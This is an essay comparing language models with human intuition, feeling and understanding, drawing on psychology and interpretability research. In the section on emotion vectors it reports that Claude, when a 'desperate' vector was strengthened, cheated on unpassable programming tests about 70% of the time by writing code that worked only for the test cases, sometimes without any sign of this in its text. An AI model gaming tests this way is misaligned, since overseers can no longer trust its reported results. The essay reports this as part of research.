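People's explanations are unreliable too. The nurses who recognised infections in babies could not at first say how they knew, and someone who answers "Springfield" may invent a reason afterwards. De Varda and his colleagues argue that a model's chain, like a person's spoken account of their thoughts, need not be a transparent record. The comparison is fair, but a person can think without giving an account, whereas a model's chain becomes the input for its next steps, so even the cosine of 0.8 that Claude invented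 affected what it wrote next.

### One system or two?

An ordinary reasoning model uses the same network for immediate answers and for chains of thought, even when a question is hard. Each token in a chain of thought comes from a forward pass through that network. If each next-token output is an intuition, a chain of thought is a long series of intuitions.

Human deliberation also contains quick steps, so their presence in a model's written-out reasoning doesn't rule out calling it deliberation. Someone who works out 17 × 24 in their head recalls that 7 × 4 is 28 without deliberating. The deliberate part is keeping track of the goal and combining the results. A model can do some of this too when it writes out its reasoning, because the question and the earlier results stay in its input.

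Agüera y Arcas thinks people may also use a single system for intuition and deliberate reasoning. In the Antikythera chapter, he cites a puzzle that Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber raised about how deliberate reasoning could have evolved gradually if it depends on a system unlike anything in other animals. The puzzle disappears if the same predictor can answer at once or feed its own intermediate results back to itself. He suggests that even *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, may plan their attacks in many small steps.

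This explains how deliberation could have evolved, but isn't direct evidence of how it works. It also doesn't have to conflict with Evans and Stanovich's two types of process, because the same network could run with or without working memory.

Training can also make the two modes harder to tell apart. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same small models to prefer either intuitive or deliberate answers. The deliberate versions did better at arithmetic and the intuitive ones at most tests of common sense. But the intuitive answers used in training averaged 82 tokens and the deliberate ones 84, so the versions differed in their style of reasoning rather than in whether they wrote any.

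AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows what separate parts for intuition and deliberation would look like. DeepMind trained one network to predict expert players' moves, which gave it something like a strong player's sense of which moves are promising. A search program then used those predictions to choose which moves to explore. It followed each one through possible replies, estimated who was likely to win, and went back to try other moves.

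AlphaGo's developers could switch off its search and let a network choose moves alone. According to DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature*, a network trained further by playing against itself won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that searched 100,000 continuations per move. AlphaGo was much stronger when it used both the network and the search. This is close to how the fire commanders Gary Klein studied worked, since they quickly thought of an action and then tested it in their imagination.

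In AlphaGo, programmers wrote the rules for exploring a move and returning to an earlier position. A reasoning model has to do both by predicting tokens. It can write "Wait, let me try another way", but the same network that made the first attempt produces those words, and the failed attempt stays in its input. Training can make this kind of search effective, but nothing outside the text guarantees that the model will check every option or stop once it finds the answer.

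A system built from next-token outputs can do long tasks without a separate search program. METR, which measures AI systems' abilities, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

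A system working on a 16-hour task can use thousands of forward passes, run commands and respond to the results. A single pass can track only a limited number of cup shuffles, but that limit doesn't apply to the whole system. Likewise, the system's success on the task doesn't show that it deliberated over any single token.

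## Does a model have anything like the feeling of a hunch?

A quiz contestant is asked for the capital of Illinois and thinks of Chicago. Their stomach tightens and they doubt the answer, but they can't say what is wrong with it. A hunch like this combines a reaction in the body, a sense of how likely the answer is to be right, and ignorance of where that sense comes from. These can occur separately, as when someone feels calm and certain without knowing why. A model might likewise have something like one of them but not the others, so researchers have to look for each separately.

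### Bodily reactions in a card game

In the 1990s, the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that the body helps people decide. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, options that turned out badly in the past trigger an unpleasant bodily reaction, which steers people away from them. People may notice the reaction as a gut feeling, but Damasio and his colleagues think it can also work unnoticed.

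Dunn and Lawrence point out in a review that much of the evidence comes from a single card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players take 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins play money, $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a loss. Losses in the $100 decks average $125 per card, so players lose a net $25 per card in the long run. Losses in the $50 decks average $25 per card, so players gain a net $25 per card.

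Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, measured players' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat even slightly. Healthy players began to choose well before they could say which strategy was best. Their skin also reacted when they considered a risky choice, before they knew it was risky. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex never developed these reactions, and they kept choosing badly even after they worked out the right strategy. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does.

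Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had said. The original researchers had asked broad questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck, name the one they would choose for the rest of the game, and estimate what each deck paid on average.

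Each time the researchers asked, most students already favoured one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Students who chose well could nearly always give estimates that justified the choice. Students also reported the good strategy more reliably than they followed it.

Maia and McClelland acknowledge that this doesn't rule out unconscious biases, because the students may have worked out their estimates only when asked. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues also objected that the new study hadn't tested patients or measured skin responses. But Maia and McClelland had cited other experiments that cast doubt on both kinds of evidence.

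In one of these experiments, the good decks had the most variable results. Players' skin reacted more strongly before they chose a good deck, even though they chose those decks more often. The reaction may therefore reflect uncertainty about the outcome rather than a warning of loss.

The patients may instead have found it hard to give up a choice that used to pay, since the $100 decks look good at first. One of them pays out nine times without a loss before a card costs the player $1,250. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with damage to the relevant part of the prefrontal cortex played about as well as healthy people.

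People's bodies react to risky choices, but it is uncertain whether the reaction guides the choice. If it does, a machine without a body lacks part of the process that produces human hunches. If the reaction only accompanies what people already know, the machine may lack only part of what a hunch feels like.

### Feelings as predictions about the body

Anil Seth and Lisa Feldman Barrett have each extended predictive processing to signals from inside the body, such as heartbeat and breathing. On Seth's account, an emotion is the brain's best guess about what is causing those signals. A pounding heart feels like fear on a stage and like tiredness at the top of a staircase, because the brain uses the situation to interpret it.

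Barrett adds that people make these guesses using emotion concepts, which they learn from their culture and their own past. In her view, the brain predicts the body's needs mainly to regulate the body. For instance, it might raise blood pressure before someone stands up so that they don't faint.

A language model has no body to regulate, but it may still have learned emotion concepts such as fear, because novels, letters and forum posts describe in detail what frightens people and how they react. On Barrett's account, a model could have these concepts, which are one ingredient of human emotion, without the bodily signals that they help people interpret.

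### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they calculated:

emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity for all the emotions

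The researchers also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text. This gave them a direction in the model's internal numbers, and they could measure how strongly the model's activity pointed that way.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and wanted more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the user sounded equally happy in both messages.

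Some of this activity came before the model wrote anything. The researchers measured the vectors at the colon that precedes Claude's reply and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The correlation between these measurements was 0.87, compared with 0.59 when they used the end of the user's message instead of the colon. This resembles the way a person's feeling about a question can come before their answer, although the correlations are based on only eight prompts.

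The researchers strengthened the vectors to test whether they affect what Claude does. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data or being trusted with something important, and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, the model would then choose the activity 77% of the time over an alternative that had been equally appealing. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points, which would reduce that figure to 15%.

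The researchers also gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. When they suppressed the "desperate" vector, the model cheated about 5% of the time, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. When they strengthened the vector, it cheated about 70% of the time. In one of these attempts, the model's text showed no desperation, even though the vector was influencing its choice. Somatic markers are supposed to influence people in a similar way, but through bodily reactions, which the model doesn't have.

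The vectors also differ from human emotions in that they aren't specifically Claude's own. The same ones respond to the feelings of Claude, the user or a character in a story. They mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few tokens, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a more lasting state by training a classifier on conversations in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. The classifier did well on similar conversations, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training examples. The model may still store a lasting state in a form this method can't detect, or it may recall earlier emotions from the text when they become relevant.

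The experiments show that emotion concepts influence Claude's behaviour. They don't show that Claude feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues make no such claim.

### Emotion as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, suggested a different comparison in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He likened emotions to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation:

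V(s) = average total reward from situation s onwards

Suppose a program earns one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. If it succeeds in 30% of attempts from its current position, that position has a value of 0.3. If its next step leads to a position with a value of 0.1, the program can learn that the step was probably a mistake without waiting for the final answer.

Emotions may give people a similar early signal. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical commentary on the interview, quotes Sutskever's example of a teenage driver, who can learn without a teacher because they have a "general sense" of how they are doing. Sutskever also mentioned a man who lost his emotions but, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's second interview with Ilya Sutskever*, remained fine in many ways. Damasio's patients likewise kept much of their ability to reason but made poor decisions.

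The "desperate" vector behaved somewhat like a falling value estimate in one of the programming tasks. It became more active as Claude's attempts failed and less active once a cheating solution passed the tests. But the researchers didn't check whether the vector predicts success or failure in general, which a value function would have to do.

Even a perfect match with human intuition wouldn't settle whether the model feels anything. AlphaGo's estimates of its chances of winning helped it choose moves, whether or not it felt anything when it was losing.

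### Why a token's probability is not confidence in a claim

Confidence seems easier to find in a model, because every forward pass produces probabilities. But those probabilities apply to tokens, and people can express the same claim in many ways. Suppose that a model gives its possible replies about Illinois these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Springfield." | 0.4 |
| "It's Springfield." | 0.3 |
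| "The capital is Springfield." | 0.2 |
| "Chicago." | 0.1 |

No single reply has a probability above 0.4, but the first three all give Springfield as the answer, and their probabilities add up to 0.9. Someone who looked only at the probability of the most likely reply would greatly underestimate the model's confidence in that answer.

In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published a method that deals with this problem. They sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the uncertainty across the groups:

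uncertainty = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

This value is zero if every answer means the same thing, and rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. For the four replies in the table, it is 1.28 if we count each one separately but 0.33 if we group them into Springfield and Chicago.

A base model predicts what people write, so even the 0.9 may not reflect confidence that Springfield is the capital. In the story about the pupil who failed geography, the model might give "Chicago" a high probability. Probability is a better guide to confidence when the model is answering a factual question and the text so far suggests that a true answer will follow.

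### Calibration before and after post-training

Researchers can test whether a model's probabilities are reliable by checking its calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, if a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right.

Base training encourages good calibration, at least for predicting text, because its penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Post-training can make calibration worse. In 2023, OpenAI reported GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and so can't be phrased in different ways. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from less than 1 percentage point before post-training to about 7 afterwards.

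One likely cause is that rewarding a model only for correctness pushes it towards certainty, a side effect Ding and colleagues described in their work on Bongard.

In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT tried a different reward. They had models write down their confidence along with each answer, as a number q between 0 and 1, and calculated:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, claiming complete certainty gives an average reward of 0.40, while setting q to 0.7 gives 0.49, the highest possible average. Damani's group found that ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration, while this reward improved it without reducing accuracy.

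So post-training can make a model's confidence more or less trustworthy, depending on what developers reward. But good calibration wouldn't make that confidence more like a gut feeling, because human gut feelings are often badly calibrated. Kahneman, for example, was overconfident in his assessments of officer candidates.

### The feeling of rightness

The psychologist Valerie Thompson has studied what such a feeling does. In experiments she and her colleagues published in 2011, people gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt. They could then take as long as they liked to reconsider. When an answer felt less right, people spent longer reconsidering it and were more likely to change it.

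Thompson calls this the feeling of rightness. It depends partly on how easily an answer comes to mind, so a wrong answer that comes quickly can feel right. That would explain why someone might say "Chicago" without hesitating.

A model's probabilities may also be higher for familiar answers, but they don't have the same effect on what happens next. If "Springfield" has a probability of 0.95, the sampler will probably pick it. If "Springfield" has 0.35 and "Chicago" has 0.33, the sampler still picks a token just as quickly. Nothing in the ordinary procedure triggers extra computation when two probabilities are close.

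Reasoning models can learn to do something similar in text. Sofroniew and colleagues examined transcripts from Claude's training and found that vectors such as "unsettled" and "paranoid" were active when Claude kept rechecking an answer in a long chain of thought. In one transcript, Claude wrote that it kept second-guessing itself.

If an internal sense of doubt caused the rechecking, that would closely match what Thompson describes. But the vectors may have been active only because the text already sounded anxious. Researchers could test this by strengthening the "unsettled" vector just after a model's first answer and seeing whether the model checks that answer more often. They would also need to know whether the vector is usually more active after wrong answers.

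### Inventing an explanation

People often don't know why an answer feels right, but they usually give a reason when asked. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Almost four times as many people chose the pair on the far right as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

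Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common beliefs about why anyone would behave that way. A shopper who says they chose a pair of stockings because it was well made is giving a sensible reason, whether or not it influenced the choice.

The 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's route from Dallas to Austin found a similar case in arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

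The model's training text included many explanations of how to carry the 1, so this was a probable answer to the question. Its ability to add developed separately, as training adjusted its parameters until it predicted the results of sums correctly, and no text described the resulting method. Like the shoppers, it gave a standard explanation that didn't match what had happened.

### Noticing an implanted thought

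A model that gives one wrong explanation of itself may still be able to detect something about its internal state. To test this, researchers need to know what is in that state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) therefore recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's internal activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

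In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, models sometimes said that they noticed a concept the researcher had inserted into their internal activations, and named it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but according to one summary of the paper, the strongest model succeeded only about 20% of the time. In another experiment, some models could tell their own words from words the researcher had inserted into their replies by drawing on what they had been about to write.

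A low success rate could still be meaningful if models rarely report a thought that isn't there. Uzay Macar and Li Yang repeated the test in 2026 on models with publicly available parameters. These models also detected injected concepts only some of the time, but never reported one when nothing had been injected. Base models couldn't do this at all. The ability appeared during post-training, so learning to predict human descriptions of inner life evidently wasn't enough to produce it.

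In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that the models they tested could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it, which looks more like a hunch. When the models had to name the concept, they tended to invent one, usually a common word for something concrete.

This resembles the contestant who senses that something is wrong with "Chicago" but can't say what. But the contestant is reacting to an ordinary thought of their own, whereas the researchers had artificially disturbed the models' activity. A model that can detect an injected pattern might be unable to detect that its own answer is wrong.

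### Which internal states can a model report?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find out which parts of a model's normal activity it can put into words. They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It measures how a small change in the numbers at one layer would alter the model's final numbers, for the current token and all later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a grid of numbers J for each layer ℓ, which researchers can apply before converting the layer's activity into words:

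reading at layer ℓ = softmax(rescale(h_ℓ × J_ℓ) × W)

The new lens shows which words the model's current activity tends to make it write at some point. Averaging over many texts picks out concepts the model could mention in many situations, even if it isn't about to mention them.

For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby.

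They then divided the model's representation of each concept into a part the lens could read and a part it couldn't. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation. Replacing that part with the equivalent for another concept made the new concept one of the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder did so in only 5%, and this small effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part.

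Some of this difference follows from the method, because the lens picks out activity that affects the model's words. Less predictably, much of a concept's representation has almost no direct effect on what the model reports. When the researchers suppressed the readable activity, the model remained fluent but performed poorly on more complex reasoning. This suggests that much of its ordinary language processing takes place in activity it can't report.

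Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that a theory of human consciousness inspired the study. According to that theory, the brain has a global workspace that makes a small part of its activity available for speech, reasoning and planning. Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude has something with a similar function, but take no position on whether it has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work, agrees that the results do not establish whether Claude has experiences.

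A test of grammar provides the best parallel with not knowing one's reasons. The researchers gave Claude a passage that called for a past-tense verb and asked it to predict the next word. Claude chose a suitable word, so it must have used information about the tense, but "past" never appeared among the words the lens picked out. When the researchers gave it the same passage and asked when the events took place, "past" did appear.

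People do much the same when they speak. A native speaker of English says "Yesterday she walked home" without thinking about the past tense, but can usually name it if asked. The neonatal nurses, however, needed interviewers' help to name the signs they were using.

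## What does the comparison show about understanding?

People have used the comparison with intuition to argue both that language models understand what they write and that they don't. The sceptical argument runs:

1. Intuition is not understanding.
2. A language model has only intuition.
3. So a language model does not understand.

The favourable argument starts from people instead:

1. Human understanding is largely intuitive prediction.
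2. Language models make intuitive predictions.
3. So language models understand.

The sceptical argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The favourable argument isn't valid as it stands. In the same way, a shopping list isn't a sonnet just because both consist largely of ordinary words. To be valid, the favourable argument needs the stronger premise that intuitive prediction is enough for understanding.

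As a working definition, understanding a sentence means being able to draw the right conclusions from it. Someone who has only memorised "The capital of Illinois is Springfield" can answer the quiz question, but someone who understands the sentence also expects the governor to work in Springfield and knows that Chicago won't become the capital just by growing. This definition leaves aside whether understanding also requires conscious experience.

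### Experts who can't explain themselves

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that the best human understanding is intuitive. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear by feel and may have forgotten the rules. The Dreyfuses argued that experts stop needing the rules rather than learning to apply them faster, so we should judge their understanding of driving by how they drive, not by what they can explain.

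The brothers tried this with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard about once a second. The sums left him little capacity to analyse the game, but he more than held his own. This was an informal demonstration with one player, and he may still have managed some analysis between sums.

Herbert Simon, whose AI research Dreyfus attacked, disagreed with him about how intuition works. In a 1987 article on managers, Simon called intuition and good judgement "analyses frozen into habit". On his view a computer could have intuition, whereas Dreyfus thought human skill depends on having a body and a life among other people. But on both accounts, a master's immediate move expresses what the master has grasped about chess.

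Sceptics can reply that Simon's experts did the analysis first and their habits only store the results, while a model never did any analysis. That reply is weaker for the neonatal nurses, who learned to recognise some signs of infection by observing babies, without starting from a rule.

So some intuitions rest on understanding, but others don't, such as thinking of Chicago only because it is famous. This supports only the weaker premise that intuition doesn't always rest on understanding, which is not enough to support the sceptical conclusion.

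The premise that a model has only intuition is doubtful too. Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two facts in one forward pass to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and reasoning models write out long chains of steps. As Scott Alexander pointed out, the goal of training doesn't determine what the trained system does when it thinks.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment that challenges the favourable argument. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A.

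One day the octopus cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. A doesn't notice the switch while they chat about everyday matters. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies with praise, and A still doesn't notice, because B often praised A's ideas. Then a bear attacks. A grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

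Bender and Koller distinguish form, such as the marks on a page, from meaning, which links form to something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn this link because it never encounters what the words are about. If they are right, the octopus in their thought experiment predicts well without understanding anything, so prediction is not enough for understanding.

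The bear example is the weaker part of the octopus argument. Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, which produced useless suggestions, but current chatbots give sensible advice. These chatbots have read about bears and the octopus had not, so the octopus may have failed because it had too little text, not because text lacks meaning.

The point about reference is harder to answer. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, a philosopher and a linguist, suggest that a model's words may refer to things the way many human words do. Someone who has never been to Illinois can still talk about Springfield, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who have been there. A model learned the name from such speakers too. Whether that is enough for its words to refer may depend on whether a model can intend to use a word as others do, which is disputed.

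Many current models also train on images, so the argument about pure form no longer fully applies to them. Reference also isn't enough for practical understanding, since a tourist can point to Springfield on a map without knowing what a state capital is.

### Theories that go beyond the data

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg object to how the favourable argument describes people. They accept that prediction matters, but argue that in important cases people start from a theory about causes and use it to decide what to look for and what to try. Someone can also believe a theory that the existing data don't yet support, and then produce the data that would support it. They argue that AI, by contrast, predicts from data that already exist.

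Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. By 1900, most recorded attempts had failed, so a system that extrapolated from them would have predicted more failures. The Wright brothers believed the main unsolved problem was controlling the aircraft. They built gliders to test their ideas, and when the gliders produced less lift than published figures implied, they built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves.

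In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) replies in effect that next-token training does more than extend a record. He thinks it follows an old scientific method, in which an experimenter changes one circumstance at a time to see whether the result changes. "The capital of Illinois is" and "The capital of Texas is" differ in one word and have different continuations, so the name of the state makes a difference. "Illinois has its capital in" has the same continuation as "The capital of Illinois is", so that change of wording doesn't matter. With enough varied text, training can pick out which circumstances matter.

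Pietsch adds that the structure a model finds in text matches the world only if developers choose the text well. His account also doesn't cover how the Wrights decided which wing to test next. But much human understanding doesn't involve choosing what to test next either. Most people who understand what a state capital is learned it from others and never tested a theory about it. Felin and Holweg have identified something that inventors and scientists need, but it goes beyond the understanding in dispute here. They themselves say that people need more than theory.

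### A model that predicts orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The law also covers things that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as a falling apple.

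In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newtonian mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each recording the positions of the planets in one solar system. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in positions, even in systems it had not seen.

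The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict forces. If it already worked with masses and distances, this should have been easy. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with 10,000 systems, they used software to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. The software found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of systems, including one that depended on a single mass and not on distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the software found Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

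Results from the board game Othello suggest a reason. A transformer trained to predict moves chose a legal one 99.9% of the time. But when the researchers trained such networks to reconstruct the board, some often put pieces on the wrong squares and still got the set of legal moves right. Predicting moves may have taught them only as much about the board as the next move required. That training still helped with another task, judging which colour had more pieces. A transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

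Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the force test destroyed what it was meant to measure. They repeated the experiment but left the network unchanged and used a simple linear formula to read the force from its internal numbers. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The same kind of formula reached only 0.45 when applied to the raw positions, so the network's processing had made the force easier to recover. After the extra training used in the force test, the correlation was 0.05. The network's record of speed and distance had weakened, but not its record of mass.

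Internò and colleagues blame the narrow data used in the extra training, where every sun had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our solar system better than the larger test, in which the suns' masses varied. Their own formula also includes Newton's 1/r² only as one term, alongside an unexplained remainder. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know how the network handles a new task, and information that researchers can read from a network may play no part in that. The two findings are compatible, because the network may have held rough information about force without using it.

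*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the original network received its data. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Before training, nothing marked the tokens for neighbouring bins as related, and the network never fully learned which bins lie close together. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

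Liu's group gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions they could see. They then measured how well a linear formula could read two kinds of quantity from inside each network (1 is perfect):

| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long view of the past, the network came to resemble Kepler, fitting a curve and continuing it. With a short view it came to resemble Newton. The task explains much of this. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly:

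next = current + (current − previous) + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions show where the planet would go if nothing pulled on it, so the network only had to work out the pull. It also didn't have to infer the sun's mass, which was the same in every simulation.

The Kepler-like network made better predictions than the Newton-like network, which represented the force behind the orbits. If we judged them by prediction alone, the Kepler-like network would seem to understand orbits better. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newton-like network would work better in situations outside its training, but they haven't tested this.

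Chatbots have the advantage of being trained on text that states Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa's group gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions along a planet's path and the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. The models' estimates of the force at the other positions were mostly poor. This was a small test of models from 2025, but it suggests that a model that can state a law may not recognise where it applies.

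### People who throw balls and misjudge them

People can also handle moving objects successfully without understanding how they move. In 1980, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed students drawings of curved tubes lying flat, seen from above, and asked how a ball would move after leaving a tube. The ball moves in a straight line, because nothing pushes it sideways once it is out. About half the students drew a curved path for a spiral tube.

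Many people who make this mistake think the tube gives the ball a force that keeps it curving for a while. This idea resembles a medieval theory of motion. Yet the students presumably threw and caught balls without trouble.

In later experiments by Mary Kaiser and her colleagues, people did better when asked about water leaving a curved hose. When they watched animations of the ball, they tended to pick the straight path as the natural one. Someone can therefore expect the right motion and still give the wrong answer about a drawing. A badly chosen test can miss what people know, just as the extra training may have hidden what the orbit network had learned.

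These studies weaken both arguments. If people can predict everyday motion well while holding a false theory of it, predicting well isn't enough for full understanding. But if we conclude that the orbit network understood nothing because it lacked Newton's law, we should say the same about half of those students, who clearly know a good deal about how balls behave.

### Right definitions, wrong uses

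A student who wrongly thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it that way and write haikus to match. Because people's mistakes are consistent in this way, a few well-chosen questions can show whether a person understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that the same questions can mislead when a language model's mistakes are not consistent. They call the resulting illusion "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of legend.

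In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they gave wrong answers to 40% of requests to write an example, and 40% of requests to edit one. They misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. (The published figure for this task is 55%, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 100%.)

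They also asked models to produce an example or counterexample of a concept, and later to judge their own output. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its output 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. But reasoning did not help on every task. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, and no model tested got more wrong.

The study has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they say nobody who understood the concept would make, but teachers know many students who can recite a definition but not use it. The researchers partly address this by also looking at models that had judged several examples correctly as well as defining the concept, and these did only modestly better on further examples. Without human error rates on the same tasks, we can't tell how far these failures are specific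 to models. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a related problem. Researchers showed models falsified definitions of technical terms, for example with something essential removed. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. A reasoning model might fill in the missing part from what it knew without noticing the gap. Sometimes it mentioned the problem in its chain of thought but still accepted the definition.

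The researchers note that people would also find some of these changes hard to spot. A reader who knows a term may supply a missing phrase without noticing, so this mistake looks more like a human one than GPT-4o's failed rhyme does. It also shows that knowing the right definition too well can lead to a wrong answer.

### Cognitive cousins

If models and people fail in unrelated ways, we can learn little about models from what we know about human intuition. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, leans towards the view that language models are our "cognitive cousins", which work on many of the same principles as we do. In an August 2026 interview on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he contrasted this with the possibility that they are an alien intelligence that has found its own way to sound human.

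His explanation is that people and language models both learn by prediction. He believes that learning to predict produces many features of the mind that scientists once attributed to innate design or the accidents of evolution. If so, a language model that learns by prediction would acquire them too.

Sripada supports this with effects that psychologists documented long before chatbots existed. People who hear a list of words recall the first and last ones best, and remembering one word tends to bring back the next. Language models show similar patterns with lists in their input. People also find a green L quickly among red Ls, but slowly among a mixture of red Ls and green Ts, where no single feature distinguishes it. Models that process images have the same difficulty. He also cites tasks in which a practised response conflicts with an instructed one, but these bear more on control.

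Carroll raised the best-known counterexample, that models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" in a way no person would. Sripada attributed this to tokenization, so on his view the mistake reflects something like the models' perception, not their thinking. He added that tallying similarities and differences in behaviour won't settle the matter, so researchers need to look at the mechanisms.

Odd patterns shared by people and language models are better evidence of similar mechanisms than shared right answers are, but the same pattern can have different causes. A person may forget the middle of a list, while a model still has every word in its input but makes less use of some of them. Sripada's case would weaken if researchers traced several of these effects and found different mechanisms in people and models.

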